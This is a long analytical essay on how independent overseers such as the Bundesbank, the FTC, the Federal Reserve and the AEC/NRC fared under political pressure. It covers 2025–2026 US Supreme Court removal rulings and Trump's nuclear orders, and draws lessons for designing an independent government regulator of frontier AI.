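Many people conclude from these disputes that public opinion protected the Bundesbank more than the law did. The constitution required a federal bank but not an independent one, so an ordinary majority could have removed section 12. Adenauer won an absolute majority in September 1957, weeks after the act took effect, and left the bank's independence alone.

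The Bundesbank sought public support by reminding Germans of the hyperinflation whenever politicians asked for easier money, a practice Ritschl traces to the 1950s. Vocke and Blessing had signed the 1939 memorandum, and Mee shows how they used it after the war to present themselves as having stood up to Hitler for sound money. This history was selective, since the hyperinflation had happened under an independent bank and the memorandum praised rearmament. Blessing had also gone to Vienna in 1938 to supervise the absorption of Jewish property into the Reichsbank's reserves.

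An overseer of AI would have nothing like the memory of 1923 to draw on, at least until a disaster provided one.

Public support also failed to protect the Reichsbank. In early 1930 Social Democrats in parliament wanted to change the law so the government could remove Schacht, but their own chancellor refused because it would infuriate the public. By 1933 public opinion could no longer restrain the government. Public support protects an overseer only where newspapers can report a dispute and voters can punish the government for it.

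The Bundesbank lost some arguments despite its popularity. In 1990 it recommended converting most East German money and wages into Deutsche Marks at two to one, but the government chose one to one for wages and a limited amount of savings. The decision belonged to the government, and the Bundesbank's statute gave it only a right to advise. In 1967, while the American government was pressing West Germany over the cost of keeping American troops there, Blessing promised the Federal Reserve in a letter that Germany would not exchange its dollars for American gold. After leaving office he alluded to political pressure and criticised his own weakness. One of the most independent central banks in the world had made a concession for the sake of national security.

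Another explanation for the Bundesbank's strength, drawn from Ritschl's research, is that the government did not need its money. The currency reform of 1948 had wiped out most domestic debt, and the London Debt Agreement of 1953 cut what Germany owed abroad. As a result, he argues, budgets posed no serious threat to monetary stability for another two decades. The government therefore had little reason to start the kind of standoff over deficits that theories of fiscal dominance describe.

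This makes the early Bundesbank a weaker test of its statute than its reputation suggests, but that explanation does not apply to 1997, when the government badly wanted the money. Public support decided that dispute, and the statute helped by making it public. Waigel needed a new law or the bank's consent to change its accounts, and the council published its objections in the meantime. In 1934, Schacht already agreed with the government, so he could commit the Reichsbank to buying Mefo bills without a new law, and he could do it in secret.

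## Who can fire an overseer: United States removal law after 2026

Dismissing an official removes the person who objected and also changes the conduct of colleagues who want to keep their jobs. When Hitler dismissed Hjalmar Schacht from the Reichsbank in January 1939, he did not need to send the bank new instructions, because the directors who stayed had seen what happened to someone who protested. The Supreme Court recognised this effect in 1935, when it wrote that someone who holds office at another person's pleasure "cannot be depended upon to maintain an attitude of independence" against that person's will.

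For most of the twentieth century, Congress protected agency heads by letting presidents remove them only for cause. This protection helped the Federal Reserve in 1951, when it allowed Marriner Eccles, a member of its Board, to contradict President Truman in the newspapers. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court took the protection away from the leaders of most federal regulators but confirmed it for the Federal Reserve's governors.

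### The law before 2025

Under the Constitution, presidents appoint senior officials with the Senate's consent, but impeachment is the only way to remove them that the text provides. The First Congress debated who else could remove officials in 1789, while creating the first departments. James Madison argued that removal was part of the executive power and that Congress could not reduce that power. Congress then worded the statutes as if the president could already remove officials, a choice lawyers call the Decision of 1789.

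In *Myers v. United States* (1926), the Supreme Court ruled against a postmaster whom President Woodrow Wilson had fired without the Senate consent that a statute required. Chief Justice William Howard Taft, a former president, wrote that a president must be able to remove officials for whom he can no longer be responsible.

The Court made a large exception nine years later. President Franklin Roosevelt had fired William Humphrey, a conservative member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair competition and consumer deception. Roosevelt's one-line letter gave no cause, although the statute allowed removal only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Humphrey died soon afterwards, and the executor of his estate sued for back pay. In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), the justices unanimously upheld the statute, reasoning that the FTC did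 legislative and judicial kinds of work and held no executive power. Congress later created many more agencies on this model.

The Court began to narrow the exception in 2010. In *Seila Law v. Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2020), it struck down for-cause protection for an agency with a single director. Chief Justice John Roberts suggested then that Congress could solve the problem by making the bureau a multimember body, but in 2026 he wrote the opinion that ruled out that solution.

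### The FTC ruling

In March 2025 President Trump fired the FTC's two remaining Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He alleged no misconduct and told them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. The same year he fired a nuclear regulatory commissioner and members of the board that reviews surveillance programmes for their effect on privacy. Slaughter sued and won in the lower courts, which considered themselves bound by the 1935 decision in Humphrey's Executor.

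Six justices ruled for the president in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026). Roberts's argument has four steps:

1. The Constitution gives the executive power to one person, the president, and makes him responsible for carrying out the laws.
2. He cannot do this alone, so other officials use his power on his behalf.
3. Voters can hold him responsible for those officials only if he can dismiss them.
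4. Congress therefore cannot stop him from dismissing an official who uses executive power.

Roberts then found that the FTC plainly uses executive power. The commission writes rules with the force of law, investigates companies, decides cases against them in-house, and sues for penalties that have run into billions of dollars. The 1935 decision depended on the premise that the FTC's work was not executive, which the Court had abandoned by 1988. The majority overruled whatever was left of the decision, except for the point that an agency with no executive power need not answer to the president.

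Roberts declined to decide whether Congress can protect the judges of specialist courts outside the main judiciary, such as the Tax Court, from removal. The ruling does not directly address lower-ranking officers and civil servants, but the law firm Jones Day expects lawyers to argue that it covers them (*SCOTUS*, 2026). Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the ruling's language could give Trump direct control over virtually all federal employees.

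The Court also did not rule on severability, which is whether the rest of a statute survives when judges strike down one clause. In a footnote, Roberts pointed out that in earlier cases the Court had removed the invalid removal protection and left the agency running, an approach that lets an agency keep its powers without its independence.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor dissented, joined by Justices Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson. She argued that the 1935 decision, in which a unanimous Court upheld the same clause of the same statute, should have settled the case. In her view, because the Constitution does not address removal, the question is left to Congress and the president, who have been creating such agencies for 140 years. She argued that they did so because some decisions, including how to manage nuclear energy, should depend on expertise as well as on who is in office. She also pointed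 to founding-era bodies such as the Sinking Fund Commission, which managed public debt and whose members included the chief justice.

Roberts replied that the president could have removed the chief justice from that commission, though not from the Court. His stronger reply was that the dissent relied on the result of the 1935 case without defending its reasoning, since nobody now claims that the FTC has no executive power. Sotomayor is partly right about the history. The 1789 debate was about whether the president could remove officials without the Senate's consent, and the House did not vote on a for-cause limit. But Madison said that legislators could not diminish the power, and early presidents agreed.

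### The Federal Reserve ruling

On 20 August 2025 William Pulte, who runs the federal housing finance regulator, published a letter accusing Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, of mortgage fraud. He alleged that in 2021, before she joined the Board, she had claimed two homes as her principal residence to get better loan terms. Within half an hour Trump posted that she must resign, and on 25 August he sent her a dismissal letter. No president had tried to fire a governor before in the Federal Reserve's 111 years. Cook denies the allegations, according to PBS News' *Supreme Court says Fed's Lisa Cook can keep her job for now* (2026).

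A district court ordered that she stay in office during her lawsuit, and the government asked the Supreme Court to suspend the order. The Court refused, 5–4, in *Trump v. Cook* (2026). Roberts wrote this opinion too, joined by Justice Brett Kavanaugh and the three dissenters from the FTC case. He rejected three arguments, any one of which would have left the protection with almost no effect.

The government first claimed that courts could not review the president's decision that he had cause. Roberts answered that judges have to interpret "for cause" because the phrase is in the statute. The government then claimed that cause covers any concern about a governor's conduct, ability, fitness or competence, short of a policy disagreement. Cook argued that it covers only poor performance in office and ineligibility for office, which would have excluded anything she did privately before her appointment.

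The Court accepted neither definition and instead set a "substantial threshold" that depends partly on how serious the alleged misconduct is and how closely it relates to the governor's duties. The main question is whether the stated reason shows that the person is unfit or the president just wants a "more congenial" replacement. Roberts worried that a lower threshold would let any past misstep serve as a pretext for removal, and that governors would keep that risk in mind when they voted.

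Third, the government argued that a court could not keep a dismissed governor in office during a lawsuit and could at most award back pay later. Humphrey's heirs got back pay, but he never returned to the FTC. The majority held that judges may protect a sitting governor until the case ends, because otherwise a president could unlawfully keep someone out of office for years.

Cook kept her post on a narrower ground. An officer with a fixed term and for-cause protection has a right to notice and a chance to reply before dismissal, under a rule the Court stated in 1901. The president owed her at least an explanation of the evidence, a way to respond and a deadline. He could have met these requirements through an exchange of letters, but a social media post was not enough.

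The ruling did not decide whether Cook did what Trump alleges, or whether that would justify removing her. A footnote allows him to try again with proper notice, and she could then return to court. In Semafor's *Supreme Court punts on future Fed firings*, Graham Steele, a former Treasury official, said it "remains to be seen" how a second attempt would fare. Protection against dismissal without proper notice is now strong, but nobody knows how much protection remains once notice is given.

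### One history for the rule and the exception

The two rulings are consistent only if the Federal Reserve is different from the FTC, and Roberts relied on history to show that it is. Congress printed so much money during the Revolutionary War that the currency became almost worthless, so it chartered a bank whose directors answered to private shareholders. The First Bank of the United States followed in 1791. Alexander Hamilton wanted it to have private directors because they could resist "the temptations of momentary exigencies". The president appointed only five of the 25 directors of the Second Bank, chartered in 1816. Roberts concluded that the founding generation had kept monetary policy away from presidents and that the Federal Reserve continues that tradition.

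Justice Clarence Thomas, dissenting, called this ahistorical. He argued that the early banks managed their own property and had no power to govern anyone, while the Federal Reserve Board can fine banks a million dollars a day and ban people from the industry. The Federal Reserve's founders had not claimed to follow the early banks either. Paul Warburg, who did much to design the Federal Reserve, admired the German Reichsbank, which he called "the most perfect organization of its kind" in 1907. In Thomas's view, the Court "endorses a contradiction" by giving all executive power to the president and then letting the Board use some of it without him.

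The other dissenters in that case made more limited objections. Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Justice Neil Gorsuch, thought the Court should not issue a comprehensive opinion so early in the lawsuit, and Justice Amy Coney Barrett thought it should not discuss the constitutional question at all. Only Thomas argued that the Federal Reserve must lose its independence. But the government had not contested the Fed's independence, so the Court settled the question without hearing a full argument against it.

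Sotomayor and Kagan also doubt the distinction, for the opposite reason. In May 2025, the Court first set the Federal Reserve apart in an interim order about other dismissed officials. Kagan replied that the Fed's independence rests on the same foundations as that of those officials, according to Axios' *What the Supreme Court has said about Trump's ability to fire Fed* (2025). In her dissent in the FTC case, Sotomayor called the majority's position a "half-baked theory of executive power" with undefined exceptions, the ABA Journal reported.

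This objection is hard to answer. Roberts read the tradition of central banking broadly enough to extend the early banks' protection to a far more powerful institution. But he gave little weight to more than a century of protected commissions because, he reasoned, long practice cannot make an unconstitutional arrangement valid. The example of the founding-era banks supports an independent monetary authority, but not obviously one that also fines and bans people. Kavanaugh openly acknowledged another consideration, the economic turmoil that could follow if the Court left the Federal Reserve's status in doubt.

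### Could an AI overseer claim the exception?

An AI overseer with real authority would make testing rules, inspect laboratories, order developers to delay releases and fine those that refused. These are close to the functions that made the FTC an executive agency. The overseer would therefore need an exception to the president's removal power, and the Federal Reserve's is the only one the Court has confirmed for a body of this kind.

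Supporters of an independent AI overseer could argue that its purpose justifies protection from removal. Race pressure is a good example of what Hamilton called momentary exigencies, and an overseer that seems to take orders is unlikely to reassure people about a dangerous model. But Justice Kavanaugh wrote that a distinct historical tradition matters most constitutionally, and no founding-era institution inspected private technology independently of the president. In 2025 the Court also described the Federal Reserve as a "quasi-private" body with a unique structure. Congress could copy that structure, with industry-owned regional boards, but the overseer would still lack the historical tradition.

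Giving the job to the Federal Reserve would probably fail too. In a footnote to the Cook ruling, Roberts warned that the Court was not approving new regulatory powers that are "attenuated from monetary policy". The Federal Reserve already supervises banks, so it might set rules for how they use AI models. Deciding whether a laboratory may release a model is much further from monetary policy, and a lawsuit over that power could endanger the governors' current protection from removal.

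An AI overseer would therefore almost certainly serve at the president's pleasure, at least while the Supreme Court's present majority lasts. Gorsuch, who agreed with the FTC ruling, warned that Congress had given agencies sweeping powers on the assumption that presidents would not control them. A president could now combine those powers against a disfavoured business, and Congress would usually need a veto-proof majority to take them back. A licensing power over frontier models carries the same risk. The president could use it to hold back a critic's model and approve an ally's, then claim that an expert agency had made the decision.

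### What Congress can still write

Congress can still set conditions for who holds the office. It could require the head of an AI overseer to have experience in testing software or running safety inspections, and the Senate can reject a nominee. But these rules limit only who can replace a fired overseer. The FTC's statute allows no more than three of its five members to belong to one party, and Trump stayed within that limit when he dismissed the Democrats and left their seats empty, so that two Republicans remained.

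Staggered terms used to mean that a president could replace a board only gradually. In the Cook ruling, the U.S. Supreme Court explained that when an officer has no protection from removal, the term sets a maximum time in office, not a minimum. A long term still helps a little, because the president cannot wait a few months for it to expire and must either dismiss the official publicly or put up with the disagreement.

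A quorum rule sets how many members a board needs before it can act. Its effect depends on whether developers can release models while the board lacks a quorum. Suppose the law requires three members and the president dismisses all but two. If developers may release any model the board has not blocked, the dismissals end review without a change in the law. If developers need the board's approval, releases stop, and they will press the president to appoint new members. Requiring approval is much safer for the overseer, but the president could appoint people who approve everything, and a long stoppage would give him a strong argument for an emergency exemption.

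Rules on acting officials matter for an agency with one head. The Federal Vacancies Reform Act of 1998 generally lets a president fill a vacant Senate-confirmed post for 210 days, including with officials from other agencies. Congress could instead specify that the overseer's senior career scientist takes over. That would prevent the White House from sending in its own staff, but the scientist might hesitate to defy a president who had just fired the previous head. The president could also move the scientist to another job before firing the agency's head, unless the law forbade it.

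Technical staff below the leadership may keep more protection from removal than their chief, because the Court has not yet extended the FTC ruling to them. This makes it easier for them to record an objection when a deadline forces a test to be dropped, but the protection is already shrinking. Gorsuch noted that a 2026 regulation moved "tens of thousands" more federal positions into a category without the usual civil-service safeguards.

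Congress can also require reports. It could make the president explain each dismissal and make the overseer send its test results to congressional committees. Requiring explanations would achieve little. Trump openly stated his reason for firing Slaughter in his letter to her, and it did him no harm. Requiring test results would be more useful, but an official whom the president can fire at will can delay a report, soften it or agree to classify it. Congress could instead require developers to send it their own safety results directly. The president cannot dismiss a company's engineers, though a company that depends on government contracts may still want to please him.

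Courts offer much stronger protection, because federal judges serve for life. Congress could let a judge order a delay when the evidence shows that a model is dangerous. But the U.S. Supreme Court treats the decision to sue on the government's behalf as an executive power, so a president who wanted the model released could tell government lawyers not to seek the order. State attorneys general, who answer to their own voters, could bring cases if the statute let them. Another option is a specialist tribunal to which developers apply for approval. Its judges might keep their protection from removal, since Roberts left that question open, or the Court might decide that a tribunal that licenses products is an executive agency.

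The FTC ruling leaves Congress free to create independent bodies that help it with its own work, such as investigating and informing. The Government Accountability Office, whose investigators tested four chatbots in spring 2026, already does this. Its head, the Comptroller General, serves a 15-year term, and the president cannot dismiss him. A larger GAO could test frontier models and publish the results even if the White House objected.

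It could not block a release, however, because the Court held in 1986 that the Comptroller General, whom Congress can remove, may not carry out the laws. Developers could refuse it access unless Congress compelled them, and Congress, which the president's party may control, could cut its budget. It is still probably the most secure option, and it would be most useful where officials might quietly lower a standard.

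Finally, Congress can decide in advance what happens if the courts strike down an overseer's protection from removal. Otherwise, judges would probably remove the for-cause clause and leave the president in charge of the licensing power. The statute could instead cancel the licensing power, but then a president who wanted no overseer would have a reason to attack the clause. A better fallback would transfer licensing decisions to the courts or keep a fixed testing period in force by law, so that the president gained nothing by winning the case. He could still ask Congress to change the fallback, and during a race with China it might agree.

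## Nuclear safety regulation from the Atomic Energy Commission to today

For the first twenty years of American nuclear power regulation, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) made the country's nuclear weapons, encouraged companies to build reactors and judged whether those reactors were safe. In 1974 Congress ended this dual mandate to promote and regulate the same technology by giving safety regulation to a new agency, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to rewrite its rules and make decisions faster, and opened ways to build reactors without its approval. Three weeks later he dismissed one of its five commissioners.

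### One commission with three jobs

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made nuclear technology a government monopoly under the AEC, whose main work was weapons. By 1954 officials feared that the Soviet Union, or even Britain, would build useful civilian reactors first. In 1953 Thomas Murray, an AEC commissioner, had described a "nuclear power race" and warned that if the Soviet Union won, countries short of energy would drift towards it. Few people in government thought the United States urgently needed the electricity, according to *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock 2010), published by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

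The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let private companies own reactors and required the AEC both to encourage them and to protect the public from radiation, while its weapons work continued. The act left the commissioners wide discretion over how to carry out these duties.

AEC officials wanted safe reactors, since an accident could ruin the industry, but they worried more immediately that the industry would never develop. In 1955 Commissioner Willard Libby feared that nuclear power would be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation". Congress also pressed for faster development. In 1956 two members of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the AEC, proposed that the government build six pilot plants itself because Britain and the Soviet Union were pulling ahead. The bill narrowly failed, but the AEC had to keep showing progress or face another such bill.

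Walker and Wellock think this affected how the AEC judged safety. Nobody could measure the risk of an accident precisely. Officials trusted that science would answer the open safety questions in time, but they were not confident that companies would invest in building reactors.

### The Fermi 1 permit

In January 1956 a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison applied to build Fermi 1 on the shore of Lake Erie, within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. It was a fast breeder, a reactor designed to produce more nuclear fuel than it consumes, and engineers had much less experience with breeders than with water-cooled reactors.

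The AEC required a company to get a construction permit to build a reactor, and later an operating licence to load fuel and run it. To get the permit, the company had to offer only "reasonable assurance" that the plant could operate without undue risk to the public. The AEC's panel of outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, reported privately that there was too little information to give that assurance at this site. It also doubted that the company could answer its questions in time.

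The safety committee's doubts came out because two commissioners wanted money from Congress. In June 1956 AEC chairman Lewis Strauss tried to convince a House committee that industry was making progress. He said that the company would break ground on 8 August and that he would attend, although his staff were still reviewing the application. The next day Commissioner Murray disclosed the safety committee's conclusions to show why the AEC needed research funds. When the Joint Committee asked for the report, the AEC offered it only if members kept it confidential, and they refused. Michigan's governor also asked for a copy, and the AEC replied that disclosing internal documents would be inappropriate.

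On 2 August the commissioners approved a "conditional" permit by three votes to one. Murray, who had warned about losing the race, voted against it. Harold Vance, who voted in favour, admitted that "we are doing something that we ordinarily would not do" and said waiting might delay a very important programme.

The majority had a reasonable argument. The company had promised tests to answer the committee's questions, the AEC's staff had recommended approval on that basis, and the plant could not run without a second licence. But the chairman had already accepted an invitation to the ceremony six days later, and refusing approval would have embarrassed him in front of the congressmen he had just reassured.

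Labour unions, including the United Auto Workers, challenged the permit. An appeals court agreed with them in 1960, but the Supreme Court reversed the decision in 1961 by seven votes to two. Justice William Brennan wrote that the AEC could wait until the operating licence to make a definite safety finding, and that the company was building at its own risk. Justice William Douglas dissented, calling the two-step process a "lighthearted approach" to a deadly technology. He argued that once a company had spent millions on a plant, momentum would favour the company.

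Fermi 1 started in 1963. In October 1966, loose pieces of metal blocked the flow of coolant and some of the fuel melted. The accident injured nobody and released very little radioactivity, so the plant's final safety barrier worked. But the safety committee had been right that engineers did not yet know enough about this design.

The dispute also changed the law. Senator Clinton Anderson, who chaired the Joint Committee, had asked his staff whether to split the AEC. They advised against it, mainly because a purely regulatory agency would struggle to recruit qualified people. Anderson instead proposed to write the safety committee into statute, publish its reports on licence applications, and hold a public hearing on every reactor. The AEC disliked all three ideas, but Anderson attached them to a bill it badly wanted, which gave reactor owners government-backed accident insurance. Congress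 passed the package in 1957. A legislator who wants an AI overseer could likewise attach the proposal to a bill that AI companies want, such as a federal law that overrides state rules.

### The core-cooling tests and hearings

In the late 1960s utilities ordered reactors of up to 1,000 megawatts but had run none larger than about 200. Radioactive decay keeps heating the fuel after a reactor shuts down, and a larger core produces more of this heat. If a pipe breaks and the cooling water escapes, an emergency system has to reflood the core within a minute or two, before the fuel starts to melt. In 1967 an AEC task force concluded that melted fuel might break through the containment building around a large reactor. Protecting the public therefore depended heavily on emergency cooling, which nobody had tested at a realistic scale.

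The AEC had planned since the early 1960s to build an experimental reactor in Idaho for this purpose. The project repeatedly fell behind, partly because the AEC diverted money from safety research on existing designs to its fast breeder programme. The agency's promotional side could hold back safety research by winning funds for its own projects, without having to overrule the safety staff.

In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers in Idaho ran small preliminary tests in which they heated a model core nine inches long (a real one is about twelve feet), let the cooling water escape through a break, and injected emergency coolant. High steam pressure kept the coolant away from the core, and about 90% of it flowed out through the same break. The model differed from a real reactor in many ways, so the tests did not prove that real emergency cooling systems would fail. But the AEC judged those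 systems with computer programs that had not predicted this result.

The AEC tried to keep the results from the public and even from the Joint Committee. Utilities were complaining about licensing delays, and AEC chairman Glenn Seaborg was persuading President Nixon to support the fast breeder. In June 1971 the AEC adopted "interim acceptance criteria" for emergency cooling, before its own task force had finished studying the problem.

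Accounts differ on how strict these criteria were. Walker and Wellock say they would have forced some utilities to run their plants at lower power. *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission on Nuclear Reactor Safety* (2019), a 1970s book chapter that Princeton put online, says every reactor in operation or up for licensing could meet them. The same month, the AEC cancelled experiments at its Oak Ridge laboratory in which fuel rods had swollen and burst at temperatures hundreds of degrees below the criteria's limit. William Cottrell, who directed nuclear safety research there, protested that "no one really knows what will happen in a reactor core" when it loses its coolant.

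The challenge to the criteria began with Dan Ford, an economics graduate in his twenties. In spring 1971 he found an official notice giving the public 30 days to request a hearing on a new reactor near Boston. He joined the Union of Concerned Scientists, an MIT-based group that published a report on the failed tests that July. When its members visited Oak Ridge in November, they were surprised to find that the AEC's own scientists largely shared their doubts.

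The AEC held a single hearing on core cooling for all reactors, hoping to settle the technical questions. It opened in early 1972 and took 135 days over a year and a half. The AEC's critics could cross-examine its experts, which made doubts the experts had held privately part of the public record. Philip Rittenhouse of Oak Ridge named colleagues who shared his reservations. The record also included a 1971 memorandum in which Morris Rosen and Robert Colmar of the AEC's regulatory staff argued that nobody could predict the cooling systems' performance well enough to base licences on it.

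The safety committee refused to take part in the rule-making hearing in person. Its chairman told the AEC in *ACRS Participation in Rule-Making Hearing* (Siess, 1972) that the committee would advise the public only in written consensus reports. That policy may have protected individual members from pressure, but it also kept their disagreements out of the hearing.

The final rule, issued at the end of 1973, made modest changes, such as lowering the maximum allowed temperature of the metal around the fuel from 2,300 to 2,200 degrees Fahrenheit. The consumer advocate Ralph Nader and others asked for 20 plants to shut down or reduce power, arguing that the interim criteria were inadequate. A federal appeals court upheld the AEC's refusal in 1975, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *Nader v. NRC* (1975). The court held that testimony against the agency's conclusion was not enough to require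 a shutdown.

When the Idaho test reactor finally began running in the late 1970s, the emergency water cooled the fuel better than the models had predicted. The AEC's engineers had probably been right about their designs, but the agency had lost the public's trust because it hid bad news about a technology it was promoting.

### The split of 1974

By then both sides of the dispute had reasons to want a separate regulator. Critics compared the AEC to a fox guarding a henhouse, and utilities wanted quicker licences. After the Arab oil embargo of 1973 and 1974, Nixon asked Congress for an agency that would focus on licensing and presumably speed it up. In this case, worry about energy security helped create an independent overseer.

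President Gerald Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act on 11 October 1974, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) opened the following January. The AEC's weapons and development work went to a separate agency that became part of the new Department of Energy in 1977, according to *Atomic Fission* (Wellock and Boyle, 2025). The NRC is run by five commissioners, no more than three from one party, who serve staggered five-year terms. The act gave them the same protection from removal without cause as members of the Federal Trade Commission, and no one responsible for developing reactors could overrule them on safety.

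Moving reactor licensing from the AEC to the NRC, which was not responsible for promoting the industry, made a difference after March 1979, when about half of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The NRC stopped granting operating licences until February 1980 and granted no full-power licence until that August. In 1971, after emergency cooling failed in tests on a nine-inch model reactor, the AEC had quickly issued criteria that let licensing continue. The cases differ because a real accident is far stronger evidence than a model test, and Three Mile Island drew national attention. Still, the AEC would have found such a long pause much harder to accept, because it was also responsible for the industry's growth.

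The NRC's independence did not ensure that it regulated well. Malfunctions like the one at Three Mile Island had already happened at other plants, but nobody had collected the reports and warned the operators. The NRC also lacked some powers, such as the power to compel states to plan evacuations. New York refused to plan one for the Shoreham plant on Long Island to keep it from operating.

The NRC also had no authority over nuclear weapons plants, which later got their own advisory overseer, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board. It could not license most of the government's own reactors either. Congress partly closed this gap in the 1974 act, which requires an NRC licence for an Energy Department demonstration reactor that feeds a utility's grid or is meant to show that a design is suitable for commercial use. The department can still build a reactor purely for research without an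 NRC licence.

### Trump's orders of May 2025

On 23 May 2025 Trump signed four executive orders on nuclear energy. One of them, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025), accused the agency of protecting Americans "from the most remote risks" while ignoring the resulting economic and geopolitical harm. It called abundant energy a national-security interest and named AI among the industries that nuclear plants could power. The AI race was thus already part of the case for overriding an independent regulator in another industry.

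The order directed the NRC to:

- decide on any new reactor within 18 months, and on keeping an existing one running within a year
- rewrite all its regulations within 18 months, working with the White House budget office and the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the administration's cost-cutting team
- cut staff, though some offices, such as the one that licenses new reactors, could grow
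- reduce the safety committee to the minimum that the law requires
- reconsider the assumption that any dose of radiation, however small, carries some risk
- weigh the economic and security benefits of nuclear power alongside safety

The NRC charges applicants by the hour, and the order enforces its deadlines by capping those fees. If a review runs long, the agency has to finish it without payment. The clock stops only when the applicant is at fault, so a hard technical question does not give the NRC more time.

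Weighing the benefits of nuclear power partly restores the dual mandate. Congress began this with the ADVANCE Act of 2024, which directed the NRC to regulate efficiently and not "unnecessarily limit" the benefits of nuclear energy. The NRC could comply simply by working faster. Trump went further and declared that the NRC's mission "shall include facilitating nuclear power". The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Directs Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025) describes the aim as balancing safety concerns against economic and security benefits.

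White House review may matter more than any single rule. A February 2025 order had already told independent agencies to send major regulations to the White House budget office before issuing them. The commissioners still vote on their rules, but the president's staff can privately press for changes first. The NRC raised no public objection and said it would "comply with White House directives", according to ExchangeMonitor's *Trump wants wide-ranging NRC overhaul within 18 months* (2025).

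The White House said at the time that the orders would not remove any of the five commissioners, according to NBC Los Angeles' *Trump signs orders to overhaul Nuclear Regulatory Commission, speed reactor deployment*. On 13 June Trump dismissed one of them, Christopher Hanson, a Democrat whose term ran until 2029, in an email that gave no reason. Hanson said the dismissal was illegal, and a White House spokeswoman said organisations work better when their leaders pursue the same goals. The Supreme Court's FTC ruling of June 2026 has since removed most of the legal basis for such a complaint.

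### Reactors without a commission licence

Trump's other orders opened an alternative approval route, in which the Energy and Defense Departments can use their own legal powers to authorise reactors on federal land to supply defence sites and AI data centres. Officials said the NRC would have no direct role.

The Energy Department also runs a Reactor Pilot Program, which replaces the NRC's licensing with the department's own safety approval for early tests. The department chose 11 projects in August 2025, according to Rigzone's *Antares Successfully Tests Nuclear Microreactor*. Trump wanted at least three of them to reach criticality, a self-sustaining chain reaction, by 4 July 2026, the country's 250th anniversary.

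The programme met the target. Antares Nuclear's Mark-0 reached criticality at the Department of Energy's Idaho laboratory on 4 June, and Valar Atomics' Ward 250 followed in Utah on 18 June. In early July the department announced a fourth, Aalo Atomics' Aalo-X (Department of Energy, 2026). The Utah reactor was the first under the department's authority outside the national laboratories, according to POWER's *Valar Atomic's Ward 250 Becomes Second Reactor to Go Critical* (2026). The department gave the reactor's safety analysis preliminary approval in February and final approval on 23 April. Valar started the reactor eight weeks later, on a site that had been empty nine months before.

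These were "zero-power" tests, in which the core produces almost no heat. They check the physics of the chain reaction, and the Mark-0 test did not need flowing coolant, according to New Atlas' *Modular next-gen US nuclear reactor goes critical* (2026). They therefore cannot show whether a reactor that has been running can get rid of its heat when something breaks, which was the question at the 1972 hearings. Valar likewise says that only power operations "prove the engineering".

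A light review may suit such small reactors. Ward 250's first power tests will produce only 100 kilowatts of heat, compared with roughly 3,000 megawatts in a large commercial plant, so even a bad accident would release far less radioactivity.

A stronger objection is that the Energy Department promotes the programme, had to meet the president's deadline for it, and also approves its safety analyses. The department is the successor to the promotional half of the AEC, which Congress split in 1974 to separate promotion from regulation. The programme is also close to the limit that Congress set then. Valar describes its power tests as "non-commercial", which fits the exception for research. But the department says that the Antares test will inform the design and licensing of commercial reactors, and a court might see that as demonstrating a commercial design.

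The military route is also growing. In August 2026 the Army awarded up to $2.2 billion to five companies to build and run microreactors at its bases, according to ExecutiveGov's *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data*. In October Fort Benning in Georgia assessed a location for three of the reactors, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Issues Pathway for DOE-Tested Reactors, Radiant FONSI* (2026).

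### What the NRC had changed by late 2026

The deadline for rewriting the regulations fell on 23 November 2026. By then the NRC had issued several final rules:

| 2026 | Subject | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 25 March | Licensing of advanced reactors (Part 53) | New optional framework, which relies more on estimated accident probabilities |
| 29 April | Environmental reviews | More routine decisions need no environmental assessment |
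| October | Test data | Developers can reuse Energy and Defense Department data in commercial applications |
| 3 November | Contested licence hearings | Three tracks with strict completion dates, and fewer documents to disclose |
| 17 November | Safety committee | Reviews only what the law requires, with a focus on novel issues, from February 2027 unless the NRC receives significant objections |

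Some of this would have happened without Trump. In 2019, Congress told the NRC to modernise reactor licensing, which led to Part 53. The agency proposed the environmental rule in July 2024 and treats it as separate from the order, according to National Law Review's *NRC Amends and Expands NEPA Categorical Exclusions for Routine Licensing Actions* (2026).

One change to Part 53 shows the order's influence more clearly. The draft required operators to keep the public's radiation doses "as low as is reasonably achievable", and the final version does not. *What Part 53 Previews For Future Rulemakings* (Campbell, 2026), a law firm's analysis, suggests this could signal the NRC's wider approach. The NRC told commenters that its general radiation standards are sufficient. Those standards still apply for now, so dropping the requirement may have little immediate effect on public doses.

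The October rule is the best evidence that the NRC has kept some independence. Trump's order directed the NRC, when reviewing designs the two departments had tested, to consider only risks they had not already addressed. The final rule lets developers reuse the test data but still requires the NRC to review each application independently. After 136 public comments, the agency added a passage confirming that its safety standards had not changed.

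Opponents, including the Union of Concerned Scientists and the state energy agencies of Oregon and New York, filed objections. According to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*, commenters warned that some of the data may be classified and that the Energy and Defense departments accept different levels of risk and use different containment methods. Classification is the more serious worry because outsiders could not do what Ford's group did if the test results were secret.

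The new hearing rules restrict the process that Ford's group used. They remove the NRC staff's hearing file from the documents the agency must disclose and exclude nonpublic drafts and some internal communications, according to National Law Review's *US Nuclear Regulatory Commission Issues Final Rules of Practice and Procedure* (2026). Internal documents and staff testimony did the AEC the most damage in 1972. However, the NRC withdrew a proposal to limit representation by nonlawyers, which would have made it harder for someone like Ford to take part.

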